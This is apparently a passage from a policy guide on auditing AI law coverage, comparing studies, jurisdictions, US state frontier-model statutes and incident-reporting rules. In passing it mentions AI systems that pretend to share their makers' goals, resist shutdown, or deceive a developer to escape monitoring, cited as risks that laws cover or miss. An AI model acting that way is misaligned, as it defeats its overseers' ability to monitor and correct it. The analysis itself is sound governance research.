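All the figures so far pool bills with enacted law, so they show what federal officials and legislators have written about. An audit of the law needs the same figures for enacted documents alone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's online dashboards have a filter for this and a ready-made view of the sectors with good coverage in enacted documents. The dashboards cover about 1,000 documents from all of AGORA, so an auditor also has to separate out the US federal ones. The initiative warns that the model's tendency to overstate coverage affects these charts too.

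The tags that AGORA's annotators gave to the 147 documents from enacted federal laws provide a partial check on the pooled results. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that security was the most common risk-related tag, followed by reliability and safety. Similarly, attacks on AI systems rank first in the pooled results and robustness ranks third, just behind the unreliable governance-failure category. The top of the ranking therefore seems to hold for enacted statutes. The tags do not match the MIT list closely enough to check the bottom of the ranking, where the supposed gaps are.

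The observatory also found that about twice as many enacted documents directly address risks, such as bias or poor security, as directly address harms. More documents offer support, convene people or build institutions than fall into either group. Most of the risk mentions counted in enacted law could therefore come from research programs.

The study gives every document equal weight, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge, so a narrow section counts as much as a major executive order. Splitting large statutes into separate documents makes this worse. Five defense acts account for 111 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's 147 enacted documents. If all 111 are in the federal corpus and mention national security, counting each act once would lower that sector's breadth from 61% to 53%. If none of them mentions finance, that sector's breadth would rise from 14% to 16%. The gap between the two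 sectors would shrink but remain large.

One error in the study bears on the fraud example. The appendix table that defines the 24 risks swaps the descriptions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons, so each appears under the other's heading. The two conflicting numbering schemes for these risks probably explain the error. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* uses the same numbers as the study but pairs each risk with the right description.

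If the mistake is only in the printed table, no figure changes. The study reports the same count under each category name throughout, with 160 documents for fraud and 112 for cyberattacks and weapons. But if the model's prompt contained the same mismatched descriptions, some documents about weapons could have been counted under fraud. There are two weak reasons to suspect this. Because 61% of documents in the corpus mention national security, one might expect more of them to cover weapons and cyberattacks than scams, and finance is surprisingly rare in the documents supposedly about fraud. Neither is proof, because Congress has also considered many bills on deepfakes and impersonation. Reading 20 of the 160 documents would probably show whether they were misclassified.

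Until someone does, the 0.80 for fraud in finance is best treated as an illustration of the method. The wider finding about finance does not depend on it, because coverage of finance is scarce in every risk domain.

### The average law and the best law

Suppose a country has three AI statutes. Each fully covers one risk and ignores the other two.

| | Fraud | Discrimination | Leaks of personal data |
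|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Fraud Act | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair Hiring Act | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Data Security Act | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Best of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The country covers a third of its risks if we take the mean across its laws, and all of them if we take the best law for each risk. The second figure is closer to what a legislator wants to know, because people have a law to rely on for each risk. If the country then passes an act to fund AI scholarships, the mean falls to a quarter, although no one loses any protection.

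The mean instead measures how thoroughly a typical document deals with a typical risk. This is reasonable for studying political attention or comparing drafting styles, but it is a poor way to find gaps because any country that legislates through many narrow acts will score badly.

The low mean that Franklin reports could be mostly due to instruments that were never meant to cover most of the 29 risks. In the same analysis, 11 of the risks have almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments. They include monitoring for AI systems that only pretend to share their makers' goals, and coordination between countries in a crisis. This result is more telling because it doesn't depend on how the scores are averaged, though a law outside the sample might cover those risks.

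The two methods can give very different figures for the same corpus. In the federal corpus, only 5% of all scores indicate good coverage, but 22 of the 24 risks (92%) have good coverage in at least one document. The two exceptions are AI welfare and the devaluation of human effort.

The 92% figure is far too generous as a measure of legal coverage. The best document on a risk may be a bill that died in committee or voluntary guidance, so the comparison has to start with binding law in force. The method is also very sensitive to mistakes because it uses the highest score for each risk, so a single false score can make a risk look well covered. If a model wrongly rated coverage as good in 1% of cases, a corpus of 684 documents with no real coverage of a risk would contain about seven false ratings, and the chance of at least one would be 99.9%.

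A person therefore has to read the highest-scoring provision for each risk, which is manageable for a list of 24. Multi-agent risks and concentration of power are the least certain cases, because each has only one document with good coverage. If both documents turned out to be scoring errors or bills that never passed, the number of covered risks would drop from 22 to 20.

Taking the best single law can also understate coverage. For example, one statute might require banks to check for cloned voices while another requires phone companies to do so, and together they cover more fraud than either does alone. An auditor can allow for this by listing the parties that create each risk and finding the best binding provision for each party. The result for fraud might be that the law covers banks and phone companies but not sellers of voice software, which is more useful than a percentage.

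### Giving severe risks more weight

All the figures above count every risk equally. An auditor who thinks that a gap on weapons matters more than a gap on plagiarism can use a weighted average instead:

weighted coverage = sum of (weight × coverage) / sum of weights

The Delphi survey results could serve as weights. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organizations continue as they are, with no new AI-specific measures. The next table lists the five most severe risks in that scenario alongside the federal counts.

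| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Documents that mention it | With good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Concentration of power stands out without any weighting. Experts rank it fourth of 24 for severity, and one federal document covers it well.

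The effect of weighting depends on which column supplies the weights. Suppose a country's law covers four of these five risks, for an unweighted score of 80%. Weighting by mean severity leaves the score at 80% whichever risk is missing, because the five means are nearly identical. Weighting by the chance of catastrophe gives 76% if the missing risk is dangerous capabilities and 86% if it is false information. This second method gives more influence to the worst outcomes and less to ordinary harm, such as a steady stream of small frauds.

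The estimates are also rough. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for concentration of power from 12.1% to 24.8%, so we can't tell from the survey which of the two is more likely to end in catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panelists are AI risk specialists with no forecasting record, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Each risk had its own group of raters, so a risk could also rank higher because people in its field tend to worry more.

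The same survey ranked the risks differently when it asked a different question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity, as judged by the experts who claimed expertise in overreliance. An auditor who uses weights should therefore try at least two sets and report any conclusion that changes.

Another problem with weights from the business-as-usual scenario is that the scenario already includes existing law. If a country controls a risk well, experts who know this will expect less harm from it and the risk will get a low weight, so the country will get little credit for its best law. Ratings of how much harm each risk would cause with no law at all would avoid this, but the Delphi survey did not collect them.

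## Testing whether the duty reaches the source of the risk

A law can impose a strict, detailed duty to address a risk and still not apply to the people who create it, as with the Texas ban on social scoring, which doesn't cover landlords and lenders. Measuring breadth and depth won't reveal this gap, because neither measure takes into account whom a law binds. An auditor also has to check each duty's scope, meaning the systems, people, places and times it applies to.

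### Six checks on scope

A company owes nothing under a duty if it falls outside that duty on any of the six checks below. The example for definitions comes from Smakman's *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (2025), and the others come from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* by Josephine Schwab and colleagues.

| Check | Question | Example of a limit |
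|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does the system fit the law's description? | UK rules on medical devices probably miss a chatbot sold for "wellbeing" |
| Threshold | Is the system large or capable enough? | The EU and Korea set different limits on computing power |
| Exemption | Does another clause take the system out again? | Korea's AI act exempts AI used solely for defense or national security |
| Stage of life | Does the duty apply when someone can still prevent the harm? | No duty on a public authority to assess severe AI risks applies specifically before a model's release |
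| Duty-holder | Does it bind whoever controls the risk? | An Australian online-safety standard binds suppliers of internet services, not developers of AI models |
| Territory | Does it apply where that party operates? | The only binding provisions found in the United Arab Emirates apply inside one financial free zone in Dubai |

A scorer sometimes has to read more than the main statute. In Korea, a presidential decree determines which systems the defense exemption covers, so the act alone doesn't show how wide the exemption is.

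Thresholds are the easiest part to check. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which others build products on. It sells access to the model in Paris and Seoul. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the company can rebut that presumption, it has to test the model and report serious incidents. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a model must also meet tests of how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be. The company's model therefore falls outside the Korean category, although a coverage table would show that both places regulate the most powerful models. To see how much the difference matters, an auditor could list the models on sale and count how many exceed each threshold.

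### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 19 national jurisdictions and the EU. They chose places that have some influence on how AI is used but host no frontier developer, as defined by the 10²⁶ threshold in California's frontier-model law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put those models below the threshold. Governments in the sample mostly have to regulate models that foreign companies build, so the checks on duty-holder and territory are especially important.

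The researchers looked for four kinds of provision and set a minimum standard for each.

| Governance area | What a provision must do to count |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Direct someone to assess a risk that could plausibly cause a serious incident or disrupt a whole sector |
| Evaluation and verification | Direct an identified party to measure or check something, and specify what |
| Prohibitions, monitoring and detection | Forbid a use, capability or outcome, or require someone to watch for serious incidents |
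| Serious incident reporting | Create a duty to notify someone after a serious harm |

The definition of a serious incident comes from the OECD and includes death, serious damage to health, serious violations of human rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These standards exclude some plausible safeguards. For example, a duty to report near misses does not count as incident reporting, and a duty to hold an annual audit does not count as evaluation if it doesn't specify what the auditor should examine.

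Each candidate instrument went through an eight-step scope test:

1. Confirm the jurisdiction.
2. Check whether the instrument defines general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI.
3. Check whether it is a national strategy, action plan or white paper. If so, skip the next step.
4. Check that it directs an identified party to do something.
5. Look for provisions in the four areas that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI.
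6. Exclude it if it has expired or if its makers have withdrawn or wholly replaced it.
7. Classify its legal form.
8. Decide whether it is in scope and record the result.

An instrument could qualify through either step 2 or step 5. Provisions on AI systems that escape human control, or on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always met step 5. A law written in technology-neutral language qualified only if it targeted a harm such as voice cloning and expressly covered AI-generated material.

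The researchers extracted 382 provisions from the 101 instruments that passed the test. They normally made one record per section, noting its exact wording, who holds the duty, how strong the obligation is, and details such as when testing must take place. An auditor can use these records to separate a section that binds developers from one that binds government agencies, even if both are in the same act.

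### When a blank cell is evidence

In most tables, an empty cell could mean that the law has a gap or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every type of source for that jurisdiction with a fixed set of terms, and an outside expert had reviewed the report without finding another instrument. If the team couldn't complete the search, it recorded "coverage uncertain". South Africa is empty in all four areas under this rule. Its one candidate, a draft national AI policy, no longer counted after the government withdrew it in April 2026.

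A confirmed absence is weaker evidence than a provision that anyone can read, because a better search could overturn it. The paper's total of 205 confirmed absences exceeds the 80 possible combinations of 20 jurisdictions and four areas because the team seems to have recorded many absences separately for each instrument. Counting the empty cells in the results table gives 20 gaps, or 17 if France and Germany get credit for the EU law that applies there.

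According to the paper's abstract, 16 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. The conclusion gives 15, and the difference may depend on whether Germany gets credit for EU law. Both figures include Chile, whose only instrument is a bill.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

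### Who the rules on general-purpose AI reach

Of the 101 instruments, 42 define general-purpose AI or a type of it, but 15 of the 20 binding ones do not. How much a missing definition matters depends on the duty. A ban on faking a candidate's voice applies to whoever makes the recording, so it can work without defining general-purpose AI. A duty on developers to test powerful models needs a definition, because otherwise a developer can't tell whether the duty applies.

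Most existing definitions would not settle that question. Of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues found, 27 use the term "generative AI" and eight use "general-purpose AI". Singapore's framework covers systems that generate content, so it includes a small image generator but excludes a highly capable model that does not generate content. Only the EU and Korea use a computing threshold or let an authority designate particular models.

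Definitions also affect who owes the duty. A model is the trained core of an AI product, while a system includes the other components needed to use it. A duty that covers models falls on their developers, while one that covers systems can fall on a hospital or bank that deploys them. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model and only four clearly describe a system. Many of the rest mix the two or use a vague term such as "technology".

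The provisions on assessing systemic risk often don't apply to developers. Public authorities bear 46% of these duties, and fewer than a third of the provisions apply before release. Four jurisdictions have binding assessment duties, but only the EU's and Korea's apply to developers. Brazil's apply to courts that adopt AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

More provisions cover evaluation (136), but only six of them are binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The findings section contradicts this, listing two binding provisions that reach the developer: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI Framework Act. The abstract may be right if Article 30 is weaker than the coding suggests, but a reader would have to check the Korean text before repeating the claim.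 Either way, almost all the evaluation provisions are voluntary, apply to someone other than the developer, or belong to unenacted bills.

Even when a law places a duty on the right party, it may not produce independent evidence. In 90 of the 136 provisions, the party responsible for a model or system can do the assessment itself. Most of the instruments also name a type of test without defining what counts as a pass. Only two provisions call for tests of "human uplift", which measure how much a model adds to what its user could already do.

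For prohibitions, the researchers recorded what each one targets.

| Target | Provisions | Whom a prohibition of this kind tends to reach |
|---|---|---|
| A use, such as manipulating voters | 90 | The person or organisation using the AI |
| A capability, such as resisting shutdown | 24 | The developer, who can test for it before release |
| An outcome, such as serious injury | 13 | Whoever the law holds responsible once harm occurs |

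The last column is a simplification, because a statute can also forbid a developer from selling a product for a particular use. But the targets help explain why existing law reaches fraudsters and campaign staff more easily than model developers. About half the prohibitions on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the prohibitions on capabilities. Only one provision prohibits AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none prohibits a capability for cyberattacks. Some such bans may exist in defense law, which the study excluded.

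Serious incident reporting has the fewest provisions, at 27. Nine of them apply to AI providers, and the only three that are both binding and in force come from the EU. Schwab and colleagues check whether each duty specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if nobody sends it. Only three provisions specify both a deadline and a consequence. Two are European, and the third applies to generative AI in Brazil's courts.

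Many countries use reporting systems built for other purposes. Korea's AI act has no channel for reporting incidents, but voluntary guidance asks financial companies to report AI incidents that could spread through the financial system. A bank should tell its supervisor if its AI system threatens to cause such an incident, but the guidance does not apply if a medical chatbot built on the same model gives a patient fatal advice. Korea was consulting on a further rule for operators above its computing threshold when the paper appeared.

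### How far to trust the map

Schwab and colleagues based their definition of general-purpose AI and their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which is also one of the laws they score. The EU therefore ranks as the most complete regulator partly because of how they built the measure. They set their threshold for systemic risk below the EU's and accepted definitions of generative AI, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They also repeated the main analysis without the 12 instruments that qualified only because they define generative AI by its output, and the overall pattern held.

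The study leaves out defense and national security rules because governments often keep them secret, so a researcher can't tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. An empty cell for weapons or cyberattacks therefore describes only civilian law.

Legal form can also understate the pressure on companies to comply. Japan has no binding instruments in the study, but an expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance that banks could lose their licences for ignoring. The 22% figure measures formal law well but is a poor estimate of how much of the guidance companies follow.

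The coding is harder to check than the instruments. The researchers have published the list of instruments and the definitions, but the provision records are available only on request. One researcher handled each jurisdiction, and an AI model helped extract 471 of the 587 records, including the confirmed absences. The researchers checked every proposed entry against the source and sought expert review for each jurisdiction, but they do not report how often coders agreed.

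### Tracing a harm through general law

The scope test excludes most laws that never mention AI, because Schwab and colleagues wanted to study deliberate regulation of general-purpose models. But a person whom a chatbot has misled may have a good claim under an ordinary consumer statute. The scenario method can find such protection because it starts with a harm and works back to the law:

1. Describe the victim, the product, the harm, and the companies that built, sold and used the product.
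2. List every law that might apply, whether or not it mentions AI.
3. For each law, identify the duty-holder, the regulator and any exemption.
4. Work out what the victim would have to prove, what evidence they could get, and what remedy they could win.
5. Decide whether any of these routes would prevent the harm or give the victim an adequate remedy.

An early British example is the legal analysis that the law firm AWO prepared in 2023 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the institute's policy briefing, drew on this analysis to conclude that safeguards for AI-assisted decisions did not properly protect people. According to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute also found that "large swathes" of the economy had no regulator or were only partly regulated, which left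 it unclear who would scrutinise AI there.

Parliament has since passed the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Schwab and colleagues found 12 binding provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in those two statutes, but none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. In December 2025, the government still had no timetable for an AI bill, according to Smakman, a researcher at the institute.

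The institute and AWO published a second analysis that month. It tests the law on four kinds of AI assistant:

- a wellbeing assistant that misses signs of a user's worsening mental health;
- a personal assistant that makes purchases and investments against the user's interests;
- a legal assistant that gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims;
- a companion that gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views.

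Smakman lists several reasons why existing law fails the users in these scenarios. The next table applies them to the wellbeing assistant.

| Possible protection | Where it runs out |
|---|---|
| A law written for AI | The UK has none |
| Medical-device rules | They apply only to products with an intended medical purpose |
| Data-protection rights | The user can learn how the company processes data in general, but not how the assistant behaved in this case |
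| A claim that the developer was careless | The user may have to show that the developer fell below a standard of care that is still poorly defined |

The user may also weaken any claim by relying on the assistant for too long, because victims may be legally expected to limit their losses where they can. A user who trusts the assistant may never realise that it caused harm.

MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports the analysis's conclusion that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from these assistants. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four scenarios chosen by an organisation that wants better rules. The scenarios can show that particular gaps exist, but not how many people they affect.

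Small changes to the facts can also change the answer. If the developer had sold the wellbeing assistant as a treatment for depression, the medical-device rules would probably have applied. Running each scenario several times, changing one fact at a time, helps identify which fact the protection depends on. In this case, it depends largely on how the developer chooses to market the product.

The 2023 finding was about decisions that organisations make with AI, while the later scenarios involve assistants that people use themselves, so the two analyses do not show that British law got worse between 2023 and 2025.

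### What official reviews found

Governments have also reviewed how their general laws apply to AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did so for financial services. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that federal financial regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, regulations, guidance and examinations. Most of the regulators GAO interviewed considered their existing authority sufficient, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025).

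This supports Hung and colleagues' caution that general law already regulates finance heavily. But a regulator's opinion of its own powers is weak evidence, and GAO found an exception.

Unlike the other banking regulators, the National Credit Union Administration has no authority to examine the technology companies that serve the institutions it supervises. Those institutions are credit unions, which are member-owned lenders that offer many of the same services as banks. MeriTalk quotes GAO's Mike Clements as saying that credit unions and smaller banks often rely on outside vendors for AI models. The regulator can therefore examine a credit union that uses a faulty lending model but not the vendor that built it.

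The regulator needs Congress to extend its authority to vendors. GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider doing so, but by February 2025 Congress had not acted. GAO also found that the regulator's guidance on managing model risks was too limited, which the regulator can improve on its own.

Australia's national consumer law applies across the economy, whatever technology a business uses. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the law was generally well suited to AI products. A few of the people and organisations the Treasury consulted worried about gaps, including the possibility that AI would mislead consumers.

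Existing law already fills the supposed gap for false statements by chatbots. A business can break the ban on misleading conduct even if it acts honestly and reasonably, so it can't escape liability by showing that its chatbot invented an answer. In 2022, the consumer regulator used this law to win penalties from the hotel-search company Trivago for misleading claims produced by an algorithm.

The law can also pass the cost back to the supplier. In an example from the Australian Treasury, a small business pays $1,000 a month for a customer-service chatbot that misleads its customers. The business is liable to them, but it may have a claim against the chatbot's supplier if the fault made the product unfit for its purpose.

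Omissions are harder to judge. A shop's chatbot can recommend an appliance from the shop's own range without mentioning that a competitor sells it for less. The omission may become misleading if the shop lets customers believe that the chatbot compares prices across the market.

The review did find a problem in the rules on unsafe goods. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a safety defect did not exist when it supplied the product. If a company sells a safe smart fridge in January and sends a software update in June that makes it dangerous, the defence depends only on the fridge's condition in January, even though the company still controls the software. The Australian Treasury suggests reconsidering the defence to reflect the manufacturer's continuing control.

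The rules also depend on whether an AI product is a good or a service, which are mutually exclusive categories. Manufacturers are liable for safety defects in goods. A court has held that software supplied online is a good, but that some data bundled with it may not be. The Treasury recommends clarifying the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer" and sees no need for a separate category for digital products. It found no comparable problem with foreign manufacturers, because an importer counts as the manufacturer if the actual one has no place of business in Australia.

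The outcome of the wellbeing scenario is less certain under Australian law than under British law. If the assistant counts as a good, a user who develops a recognised psychiatric illness may be able to claim for a safety defect. A user who suffers distress without such an illness has a less clear claim, because the statutory definition of personal injury excludes that distress. A legal scholar has argued that the courts might still allow the claim, but no court has yet applied these rules to psychological harm.

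The British and Australian reviews also differ over how much a victim should have to prove. Smakman treats the difficulty of getting evidence from a developer as a failure of protection. The Australian Treasury accepts that AI can make evidence hard to obtain, but considers the burden appropriate when someone seeks damages in court. An Australian consumer who wants a repair, replacement or refund has to show only that the product malfunctioned, not why.

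Even that easier route often fails. The Treasury cites a 2023 survey of consumers who had recently had a problem with a product of any kind and had taken action. The problem remained unresolved for 31% of them, and a third of the others were dissatisfied with the result. So only about 46% had reached a satisfactory outcome, even though the law formally covered nearly all of them.

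## Finding overlaps and conflicts between laws

An auditor who has recorded whom each duty binds, and when and where it applies, can also check whether two laws regulate the same thing. Two provisions overlap only if they address the same risk, bind the same duty-holder at the same stage of an AI system's life, and both apply where that duty-holder operates. A company that releases a model online offers it in every state at once, so several states' laws can apply to that release, but a restaurant chain that hires only in Ohio must follow only one state's hiring law.

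### Four results of an overlap

Suppose a country passes a Synthetic Voice Act that requires sellers of voice-cloning software to check that the speaker has consented and to keep the proof for two years. One of its provinces then passes its own law for the same sellers.

| What the province requires | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same consent check | One check satisfies both laws | Duplicate duties |
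| An inaudible mark in every cloned recording | Banks can recognise clones that slipped past the consent check | Complementary duties |
| A copy of every proof of consent, sent to an office that never reads them | Sellers do more work and nobody is safer | More burden without more protection |
| Deletion of all proofs of consent after 30 days | Sellers must break one law to obey the other | Conflict |

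To tell overlaps from conflicts, an auditor can first ask whether a firm can obey both laws. If it can, the auditor can then ask whether one action satisfies both. If the firm must take two actions, the auditor has to find out what the second prevents or reveals that the first does not. The statutes may not answer this, because they don't show whether an office will act on the information it receives.

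Two laws rarely conflict just because one is stricter. If one requires a report within three days and the other allows fifteen, a report on day two satisfies both.

A table of laws and risks can't show which laws overlap or conflict. The 160 documents on fraud in the study by Hung and colleagues form 12,720 possible pairs. One document might fund research on fraud detection while another proposes a duty for phone companies, so the two would have only the topic of fraud in common. Sorting provisions by who has the duty before comparing them should remove most of these false pairs.

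### Three state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *California SB 53* (2025) came first, followed by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

New York's RAISE Act is easy to misread because the legislature amended it after the governor signed it. A New York governor can negotiate changes before signing a bill, and legislators then introduce those changes as a separate bill (KPMG, 2026). The original act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the final version uses California's definition instead. An auditor who scored the original would be comparing California's law with a rule that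 never took effect.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same two groups, with an exception for academic research | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Risk named | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crimes or loss of control | California's definition | Mass casualties or property damage, through similar routes |
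| Incidents to report | Theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | California's definition | The Act as a whole follows the other two |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
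| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The California thresholds in the table follow a summary by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The New York deadline and start date come from CIO Dive. The Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the 72-hour deadline in the bill the Illinois legislature passed comes from *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026).

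The last row matters most for an audit in December 2026. Only California's law is in force then, so the three laws do not yet overlap in practice. They will overlap from January 2027, and the results will differ by duty.

California and New York impose duplicate duties to publish a safety framework, which sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a developer should be able to write one document for both.

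Incident-reporting rules are harder to compare. Suppose a developer discovers on March 1, 2027, that someone has stolen its model and used it to injure a person. The developer must notify a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services by March 4 and California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16. These deadlines don't conflict, because the developer can send both reports on March 3. New York's shorter deadline also adds some protection, since officials could learn of the theft 12 days sooner. But the second report adds nothing if both offices receive the same facts and would take the same action.

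If states shared the safety reports they receive, they could cut much of the paperwork without reducing protection. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have. A developer could then file once if the other states agreed to accept that filing.

The Illinois law complements the California and New York laws by adding an audit that neither requires. Each year, an outside auditor will check whether a large developer follows its own published framework. If a developer uses one framework for all three states, the audit will also check whether it keeps the commitments it made in California. The audit will not assess whether those commitments are adequate, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

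DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says they appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California's law covering transparency and Illinois's covering auditing. That describes what Illinois added, but it makes the laws sound more specialised than they are.

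*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), also compares the three. It calls compulsory disclosure "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. AEI is a think tank that generally favours free markets and limited government, so its support for any mandate is more informative than the same verdict from a group that campaigns for regulation. Its preference for disclosure over detailed safety rules is expected.

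### Reporting the same incident in California and Europe

A developer that sells the same model in California and the EU may have to report serious incidents under both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed an eight-criterion procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied it to ten cases. The procedure escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. They then looked for the same weak points in SB 53 and the AI Act, so their criticisms of the two laws come from reading the texts, with the cases as a guide.

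The next table applies their reading to four events.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model, and a person dies as a result | Report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, making a catastrophe more likely, but nobody is hurt | Report | No report |
| An AI system breaches fundamental-rights law without injuring anyone | No report | Probably report |
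| Someone steals a model, with no known harm | No report | No report |

A coverage table would show incident reporting as present in both laws, but the two duties match only in the first row. In the middle rows, each law covers something the other does not. Neither law covers the last row, so complying with both does not close that gap.

The gap exists because both laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, and a developer may be unable to see that harm. If a model helps someone design a biological weapon, the developer can find the conversation in its records but cannot see what the user does next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox at once. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires reports of near misses.

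Both laws also treat incidents one at a time. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A single conversation may not count as an incident, and the problem has no start date from which to measure a reporting deadline. European financial rules, by contrast, require firms to combine computer failures that have the same cause. For ongoing harms, the researchers suggest monitoring the rate and requiring a report when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count.

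The paper cites the wrong section for SB 53's definition of an incident. It cites section 1107, under which the theft of a model counts if it causes death, injury or property damage, but that section belongs to the whistleblower protections in California's Labor Code. The reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code, and its definition, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* quotes, mentions only death or bodily injury. A theft that cost a company $5 million and hurt nobody would meet only the Labor Code definition.

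The paper also says that SB 53 misses moderately severe incidents because of its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Those thresholds define catastrophic risk, but they don't apply to model theft, which a developer must report if it results in even one injury.

### When federal law overrides state law

A valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress has given the agency that power. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

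President Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore works indirectly. It directs agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", in words that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. The firm thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The order gives several officials a part:

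- the attorney general sets up a task force to sue states;
- the Commerce Department reviews state AI laws and identifies those it considers onerous, which can cost a state some federal broadband money;
- two independent commissions, for communications and for trade, consider whether federal rules already override state laws or could do so;
- White House advisers draft a preemption bill for Congress.

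The Commerce review has no legal effect on the laws it criticises. An auditor should record that a law is under federal challenge but leave its score unchanged until a court suspends the law, a legislature changes it or Congress overrides it.

In 2026 the White House also published a policy framework that called on Congress to preempt state laws, including those that regulate "AI development". All three frontier laws regulate AI development. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that states had kept legislating, and Illinois enacted its law the following month.

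The fight has reached the courts over Colorado's 2024 AI act, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* calls the test case. The outcome may be a poor guide to how courts would treat the frontier laws. Akerman, a law firm, argues that Colorado tried to tell developers what their models should say or do, whereas Illinois makes them disclose their safety practices, much as securities law makes companies disclose their finances. Disclosure laws could still be challenged, however, because the order calls for a list of those that may violate the First Amendment by compelling speech.

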